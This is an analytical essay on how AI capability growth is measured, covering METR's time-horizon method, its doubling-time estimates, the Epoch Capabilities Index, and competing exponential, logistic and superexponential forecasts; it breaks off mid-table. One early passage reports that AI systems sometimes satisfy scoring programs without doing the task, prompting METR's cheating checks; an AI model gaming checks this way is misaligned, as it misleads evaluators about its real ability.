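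Measuring tasks by how long they take people also allows comparisons between AI systems that are years apart. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how future systems will score on ordinary tests, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. But people can say how long a task takes even if no AI system can do it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

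*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon as a measure of AI capability. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve puts the system's chance of success at 50%.

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from three collections: a set of tasks that take a person seconds or minutes; HCAST, a larger set of longer tasks; and RE-Bench, a few research problems in machine learning. Each task has a program that scores the answer.

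METR then times skilled professionals as they do the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours.

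The AI system gets the same instructions and tries each task six times without human help. METR checks suspicious runs for cheating, since a system can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the logarithm of human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2 t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50%. Each system has its own fitted α and β. A larger α means more success on tasks of every length, and a larger β means success falls faster each time the length doubles.

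Suppose the fit gives α = 4.83 and β = 0.7. The table shows the resulting predictions.

| Human time | log2 t | α − β × log2 t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.91 | 2.10 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4.91 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 5.91 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 6.91 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 7.91 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 8.91 | −1.40 | 20% |

At 50% the left side of the equation is zero, so log2 t = 4.83 / 0.7 = 6.9, and t = 2^6.9, or about 120 minutes. This system's 50% time horizon is therefore about two hours, and its 80% time horizon is about half an hour.

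A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of success across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On METR's original suite, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

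The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A large batch of short tasks, such as a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, doesn't count as one long task, because many people could divide up the work. A long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next problem.

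The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares their times with those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon of any available system had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times for both suites. The last column converts them into growth per year.

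| Task suite | Systems released | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |

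These doubling times all describe very rapid growth but lead to very different forecasts. Over two years, the slowest rate in the table multiplies the time horizon by 13, and the fastest by about 300. The figures since 2024 are based on only a handful of systems.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the January suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could already do most of its tasks. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

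The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's account, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, although AI remains weaker at tasks that need judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information for the new doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. By the same account, GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

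A forecast from January 2026 gives some idea of how surprising this is. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above roughly 40 hours. She already considered this much too conservative when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The time horizon of a working week that METR measured is about 40 hours, the top of her range, although METR used a different suite from the one she had in mind.

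Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so if the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will go from week-long to month-long tasks in about seven months.

### How reliable the measurements are

METR knows least about the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best systems. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

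Time-horizon estimates also become less reliable near the top of any task suite. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few more successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

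So although human time has no ceiling, every set of tasks has one. METR can raise it by adding longer tasks, but then the growth rate depends partly on which tasks it adds. The change of suite in January 2026 shows how large this effect can be:

| System | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
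| Growth between them | 16-fold | 59-fold |
| Average doubling time | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

Progress between the same two systems looks much faster on the new suite. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimates for these two systems changed more than most, so this comparison exaggerates the effect on the overall trend. For all systems since 2023, the estimated doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new suite.

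Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

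The growth rate is more robust because an error that multiplies every time by the same factor c only adds a constant to the logarithm:

log2(c × h) = log2 c + log2 h

The whole line moves up or down, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that such an error could arise if more skilled people did the harder tasks, and METR's public data cannot rule this out. Those people would have finished the hard tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the time horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it did.

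### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) by reanalyzing the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the January suite. They replaced log2 t in METR's formula with f(log2 t), where f can be any smooth curve that never goes down, and fitted its shape to the data. They also estimated how hard each task was for AI from how often the systems had solved it.

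The assumption holds reasonably well for most task lengths, but in METR's suite, difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A system therefore needs only a modest improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and a much larger one to raise it from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart gives both increases the same height because both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they had not used to fit them. The curves predicted success better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from GPT-4's generation. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so this correction barely changes the most recent estimates.

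They do not dispute the exponential growth itself. METR calculates a system's time horizon without using its release date, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line when METR plots them against time.

One of their results suggests that METR's chart measures the systems' ability to solve tasks rather than minutes of human work. They calculated an ability score for each system from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Their own corrected time horizons matched less well. METR's chart is therefore a good record of which systems solved more and harder tasks, but its labels in minutes are misleading where a task's difficulty doesn't correspond to the time a human needs for it.

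Something similar could happen with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the January suite. The time horizon could rise sharply after a small improvement in AI if week-long tasks are hardly harder for it than day-long ones, or stop rising while AI continues to improve if they are much harder. Researchers would need to check each new set of tasks for ranges of length where difficulty rises unevenly.

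The time people need for a task may not be a useful scale for every kind of task. It is strongly connected to whether AI succeeds on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that it was a poor guide when METR tried the method on questions about videos.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives up the link to human time and in return can combine many different tests, or benchmarks. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. It treats a system's score on a benchmark as the result of three numbers:

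score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's discrimination, a, determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. If a is 1, a system scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

This formula can link systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks and that three systems get these scores:

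| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Let the old system's capability be 0. Its score of 50% on the easy benchmark means that the benchmark's difficulty is also 0. The middle system scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. It scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit higher, at 3. The new system scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability at 4. Real data never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together.

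The index's units and zero point are arbitrary, as with IQ. Lewis mentions that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version of the index and scores 150 on the current one, because Epoch AI changed the units. A system that scored 300 would not be twice as capable as GPT-5.

The differences between scores also depend on the formula's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness, but the shapes vary. The data are also thin. By Lewis's count, the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 systems, and a typical system has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

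Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale rises in a roughly straight line over time, although their method, like METR's, does not use dates. The line has since become steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in the index when they began to appear in 2024. Their scores have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models.

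There are signs that progress has sped up further at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the progress of the company's models, partly with a benchmark index called AECI. METR's main estimate is that benchmark progress has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and the speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3-fold to threefold (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

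### Why the shape depends on the scale

The ECI rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upward. Lewis argues that the two are compatible because they are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

The formulas show why. METR's can be written with the time horizon h in it:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

This is the ECI formula with log2 h in place of capability and log2 t in place of difficulty. If AI systems improve by the same number of units every year, a chart of log2 h is a straight line and a chart of h is an exponential curve. For this reason, Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before comparing them with the ECI.

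The next table shows an imaginary series of AI systems whose time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months. The middle column shows the number of doublings since the start. The last column gives the systems' scores on a benchmark containing only four-hour tasks, with β = 0.7 as before.

| Year | Time horizon | Capability index | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 6% |
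| 1 | 1 hour | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 hours | 6 | 80% |
| 4 | 64 hours | 8 | 94% |

All three columns describe the same systems, but the time horizon grows exponentially, the index grows linearly, and the benchmark score follows a logistic curve. A reader might conclude from the time horizon alone that progress was accelerating rapidly, or from the benchmark score alone that it had slowed after year 3.

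METR's real data show much the same pattern. Lewis found that a system's time horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points in its overall score on the suite. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

It is harder to decide which scale should be called "capability". Lewis gives two reasons not to choose the time horizon. One is that it makes recent advances look implausibly large. By METR's later estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this update, which took less than three months, would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, which is faster than the trend but not absurd.

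The other reason is that the time a person needs may itself grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, AI could improve in equal steps and still produce an exponential chart. A doctoral student in mathematics might need an hour for an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Task lengths also depend on whose time is measured. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from the engineers' daily work.

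The growth of the time horizon is still real despite this argument. Employers pay for human time, and there is a real difference between an AI system that can do an hour's work and one that can do a week's work, whatever we think about their intelligence. Hours are a more useful unit than points on an index for measuring how much work AI can take on. But the exponential growth is in the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete, which doesn't by itself show that capability in general is growing exponentially.

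Changing the scale cannot change the order of the systems. An apparent speed-up in progress is less certain, even if it appears on both the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, because both measures could have the same flaw. Around 2024, the best systems moved from METR's shortest tasks to HCAST, whose tasks resemble a series of short steps that must all succeed. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on individual steps could therefore look like acceleration when the tasks get longer.

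Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning came out at about the same time, and the ECI includes them. Lewis calculates that, on average, they separate strong from weak systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. He considers this sharper separation far from conclusive as an explanation of the speed-up, and the arrival of reasoning models in the same year explains it at least as naturally.

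## Which curve fits the data

The time horizon on METR's chart has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but a logistic or superexponential curve can look much the same over a limited period.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose that three quantities start at 1 and grow at the same rate at first. One is exponential, and the other two are logistic with ceilings of 1,000 and 100. By the time the exponential has doubled n times, a logistic curve with ceiling K has reached

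K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^n)

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 84 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After three doublings, the two logistic curves differ by only 6%, so a 6% error in one measurement could change the estimated ceiling from 1,000 to 100.

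METR's error margins are far wider than that. In January 2026, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 480. Among the systems it compared across its two task suites, OpenAI's o3 had the narrowest interval on the new suite, from 74 to 201 minutes around an estimate of 121. Even that interval's upper limit is 1.66 times the estimate, while after six doublings the exponential is 1.63 times as high as the curve with a ceiling of 100, which has reached almost 40% of its ceiling. The true margins are probably a little wider, since ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%.

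The gap between the two shapes depends on how much of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached:

exponential / logistic ≈ 1 / (1 − share of the ceiling reached)

When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, an exponential with the same early growth is 11% higher. At the logistic curve's inflection point, the exponential is twice as high, but that difference is still within the margin of error for GPT-5.

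METR's intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. But METR gives different systems mostly the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks tends to move all the estimates in the same direction. Comparisons between systems are therefore more reliable than the intervals suggest.

Individual systems scatter around the trend, which can make it look as if growth is ending. On METR's original suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released six months later, had one of 9.2 minutes. Someone comparing the two in May 2024 might have concluded that growth was ending, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached 56 minutes.

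### Why METR chose an exponential

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that the exponential curve fitted much better than the other two. A hyperbolic curve grows faster than an exponential one and reaches infinity on a definite date.

Three of METR's measurements are enough to show why the exponential fit the data so well. Kwa and colleagues found a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, which was released in February 2019. The table lists the value of each type of curve, drawn through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

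| Curve | Time horizon in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 38 minutes |
| Exponential | 5.1 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |
| METR's measurement of GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes (interval 2.5 to 10.3) |

The hyperbolic curve in this example would also have reached infinity about a day after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's curves would be less extreme because METR fitted them to all the systems instead of forcing them through two.

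METR rejects a logistic curve for a different reason. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without one, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

### A logistic curve with its inflection point in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 systems that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had reported that it would be far in the future.

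That date implies a low ceiling. The systems released closest to that date were o3, in April 2025, with a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, in July, with 109 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one levels off at around 200 minutes.

The logistic curve fits the 15 systems very closely. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, and METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon. This choice largely decides which systems count:

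| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 190 minutes instead of 170 | 400 | 0.03 |
| Predicting 20 seconds instead of 2 | 0.09 | 11 |

In a least-squares fit to values in minutes, a 12% error for a recent system counts over 4,000 times as much as a tenfold error for GPT-2, but in a fit to the logarithms of those values, the tenfold error counts about 430 times as much.

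Fitting the curve in minutes therefore gives the early systems almost no weight. If a logistic curve has a ceiling of about 200 minutes, an inflection point in June 2025 and a value close to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes that November, it puts GPT-2's time horizon at less than a thousandth of a second, when the real figure was two seconds. This error, a factor of more than 2,000, adds only about 0.001 to the total squared error. Yet about eight of the twelve doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took place before the end of 2023.

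METR's measurements give a strong reason to fit curves to the logarithms of time horizons. Its intervals typically run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, whether a system's time horizon is a few minutes or several hours. The uncertainty in minutes is therefore much larger for recent systems. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval runs from 81 to 411 minutes. A method that treats every minute of error alike gives the most weight to the least certain values, and a curve that comes within about five minutes of such measurements is probably fitting some of the noise. Ignoring old systems can still be reasonable in a forecast, because a trend may have changed.

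Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they and METR fitted their curves differently. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and they tested the logistic curve on the same systems they had used to fit it. They say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

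### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for how growth could look exponential and then stop. They treat a system's time horizon as the product of two abilities:

time horizon = c1 × base × (1 + c2 × reasoning)

Base ability comes from larger models and more training data. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models receive, and is set to zero for other systems. Each ability follows its own logistic curve. The constants c1 and c2 are estimated from the data. The fitted curve for base ability has its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning ability has its inflection point in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

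To show that this kind of product can look exponential, they proved a theorem about k logistic curves with a ceiling of 1 and evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − a) × σ(x − 2a) × … × σ(x − ka), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time and a, which must be at least 2, is the gap between inflection points. When x is below zero, all the curves are still in their early stage, and the product stays within a factor of five of an exact exponential, a constant times e^(kx). After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter and 1. In between it is approximately

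f(x) ≈ e^(−(a/2)(k − x/a)²)

The growth rate during this middle stage is k − x/a, which is roughly the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection points. Suppose each of four technologies doubles a system's ability every year in its early stage.

| Technologies still in their early stage | Growth of the product per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 4 months |
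| 2 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 0 | levels off | |

The change from three months to four would be hard to see in a few measurements with METR's error margins, so the curve could look exponential until late in the process.

In the theorem, though, the doubling time can only get longer, whereas METR's estimates have become shorter. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, growth can speed up because reasoning starts to contribute partway through. Something similar would happen if new technologies kept arriving, as in Gwern's description of progress as stacked S-curves. The plateau comes from assuming that no more will arrive. Ge and colleagues say openly that their model has a ceiling unless there are further breakthroughs, and they leave others to judge how likely those are.

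Ge and colleagues also assume that each ability has a ceiling when measured by its effect on the time horizon. But an ability can have a limit while its effect on the time horizon keeps growing. Sinha and colleagues, whose work they cite, showed that shrinking improvements in accuracy on single steps can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a system completes. If one wrong step makes a task fail, a system that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.75%, 277. The length of the task doubles each time the error rate halves, even as accuracy levels off just below 100%.

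Their comparison of different versions of the model also shows how much the fitting method matters. When they replaced the two logistic curves with exponentials, the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875, more than eight times the error of METR's simple exponential. This version includes a simple exponential as the special case in which reasoning contributes nothing, so it couldn't have done worse if both had been fitted to minimize the same error. But they fitted their models to the systems' successes and failures on individual tasks, and then compared them by squared error in minutes. The high error is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth.

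### What later systems showed

Newer systems are a better test because nobody could adjust the curves to fit them. The table compares them with the ceiling of about 200 minutes implied by the simple logistic curve.

| System | METR's estimate published | Time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 1.4 |
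| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | not given | 12 |

Ge and colleagues did not include Opus 4.5 among their 15 systems, although METR had published its estimate for that model seven weeks before the date on their paper. The interval for Opus 4.5 includes time horizons below 200 minutes, but the one Cotra reports for Opus 4.6 does not. The figures for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal.

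METR changed its tasks over this period, so the comparison is less exact. Its January 2026 task suite raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to about five hours, which is close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 but well below the interval for Mythos Preview.

The other forecasts of slower growth were also too low. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress since late 2024 might be linear. The time horizon rose by about 13 minutes a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and at that pace it would have reached about five hours by September 2026. Ge and colleagues' model with two abilities stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. At METR's doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 grows to roughly six hours by that July, but METR's lower limit for Mythos Preview was already 8.5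 hours in May.

People who extrapolated the exponential came closer, but they underestimated progress too. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours, and she added a little because growth might have sped up. She abandoned the forecast within weeks, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that were longer than eight hours. It solved four of those reliably and the rest at least once.

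In March she guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The 40 hours METR reported in November is far above her original forecast but well below her March guess. The old exponential trend was too low by a factor of about two, which is much closer than the logistic ceiling, which was too low by a factor of twelve.

However, these results rule out only low ceilings. If the time horizon is now 40 hours and the ceiling is 1,000 hours, an exponential with the same early growth would now be at about 42 hours. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the exponential would be at about 67 hours. METR's measurements of the best systems are too uncertain to detect either difference.

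### Is growth faster than exponential?

METR's doubling times have shortened, as they would under superexponential growth. They would also shorten if growth switched from one exponential to a faster one, or if METR's newer tasks made recent progress look faster. The next table uses METR's original task suite for every system except GPT-6 Astra.

| From | To | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
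| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 162-fold | 203 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 10-fold | 211 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5-fold | 115 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 8-fold | about 100 days |

These numbers look more like a change from one exponential to another than steady acceleration. The doubling time barely changed for six years, fell by almost half, and has changed little since. But on the January 2026 suite, the doubling time in the second row is 174 days instead of 211, which makes the sequence look more like steady acceleration. With so few systems, replacing some of the tasks can change which pattern seems more likely.

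The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. METR's shortest doubling time, 89 days, is for systems released since 2024, and early 2024 was a period of slow growth. An exponential curve through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of 21 minutes in May 2024, more than twice GPT-4o's 9.2 minutes. Some of the rapid growth over the next nine months was a return to the earlier trend.

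Another partial explanation is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The best systems crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated growth in those years. It can't explain the rapid growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that model was already past the range.

The latest doubling time, about 110 days, is no shorter than the 89 days METR estimated in January. If growth were strongly superexponential, the doubling time should have kept falling. But METR has changed its tasks again, so this comparison is also weak.

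People disagreed about superexponential growth well before these results. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a superexponential curve for the 80% time horizon that reached four hours by the end of 2025. When METR put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter replying to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the result strong evidence against the curve. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* also concluded that the data didn't fit aggressive superexponential growth. It predicted that such growth would matter eventually, but not much before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

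There is a theoretical reason to expect the time horizon to rise sharply at some point. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, among several workers. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might plan a large project while others did the pieces, and no project would be too long. The time horizon would then rise toward infinity after a limited improvement in ability.

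Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a related difficulty for forecasters is that it's unclear how long a time horizon AI would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

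AI could also speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026 at under 4%. If more capable AI keeps producing larger speed-ups, growth will be superexponential. The evidence so far covers about a year at one company, which is too short to tell whether progress will keep accelerating or has sped up only once.

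### Measurements that would separate the curves

The next table gives time horizon forecasts in hours of human work, starting from 40 hours in September 2026. Both logistic curves have an early doubling time of 3.6 months. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Curve | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
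|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100 hours | 68 | 87 | 98 |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 72 | 131 | 431 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 hours | 117 | 296 | 809 |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 127 | 403 | 4,060 |
| Superexponential | 133 | 576 | 55,000 |

In March 2027 the last three curves will be within 14% of each other, and METR's error margins are much too wide to separate them. A year after the start, the superexponential curve is only 1.4 times as high as the faster exponential. After two years, the faster exponential reaches about two years of full-time work, while the superexponential curve reaches about 27 years.

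A low ceiling would show up sooner. If several record-setting systems from different companies made smaller and smaller gains on the same tasks over the next year, a ceiling near 100 hours would become much more likely. One disappointing system would not be enough evidence, as GPT-4o showed.

Showing superexponential growth would require a fixed set of tasks on which each doubling took less time than the last. When METR changes its tasks, it can test some older systems on the new ones and check whether progress between those systems looks as fast as before. Without that check, a shorter doubling time may be due to the new tasks rather than faster progress.

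The tasks also have to be long enough. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or more. Once systems solved them all, the results would appear to level off even if capability kept growing exponentially. Researchers can look at the longest tasks to see whether the limit is in the test or in AI. If systems solve nearly all of them, the test has become too easy, but if the time horizon stops growing while many remain unsolved, AI may be approaching a limit.

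Such tasks are becoming hard to create and to time. Paying several professionals to spend a month each on the same task is expensive, and Cotra suspects that human working time may stop being a useful measure once tasks take several weeks. A colleague suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. A six-month project that a team could finish in two weeks would then count as a two-week task. This might be a better measure of difficulty, but growth on the new scale could have a different shape, and researchers would need to remeasure older systems before comparing it with the trend since 2019.

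## What drives the trend and what could slow it

Extending a growth curve into the future makes sense only if its causes persist. AI progress has depended on computing power (compute), the money to pay for it, and better methods for training and running AI systems. All three have grown exponentially for years. AI companies now also use AI for much of their own research, which could speed up progress further.

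### How fast the inputs have grown

The compute used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The revenue figure in the table comes from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), and the other rates come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compiles many earlier estimates.

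| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
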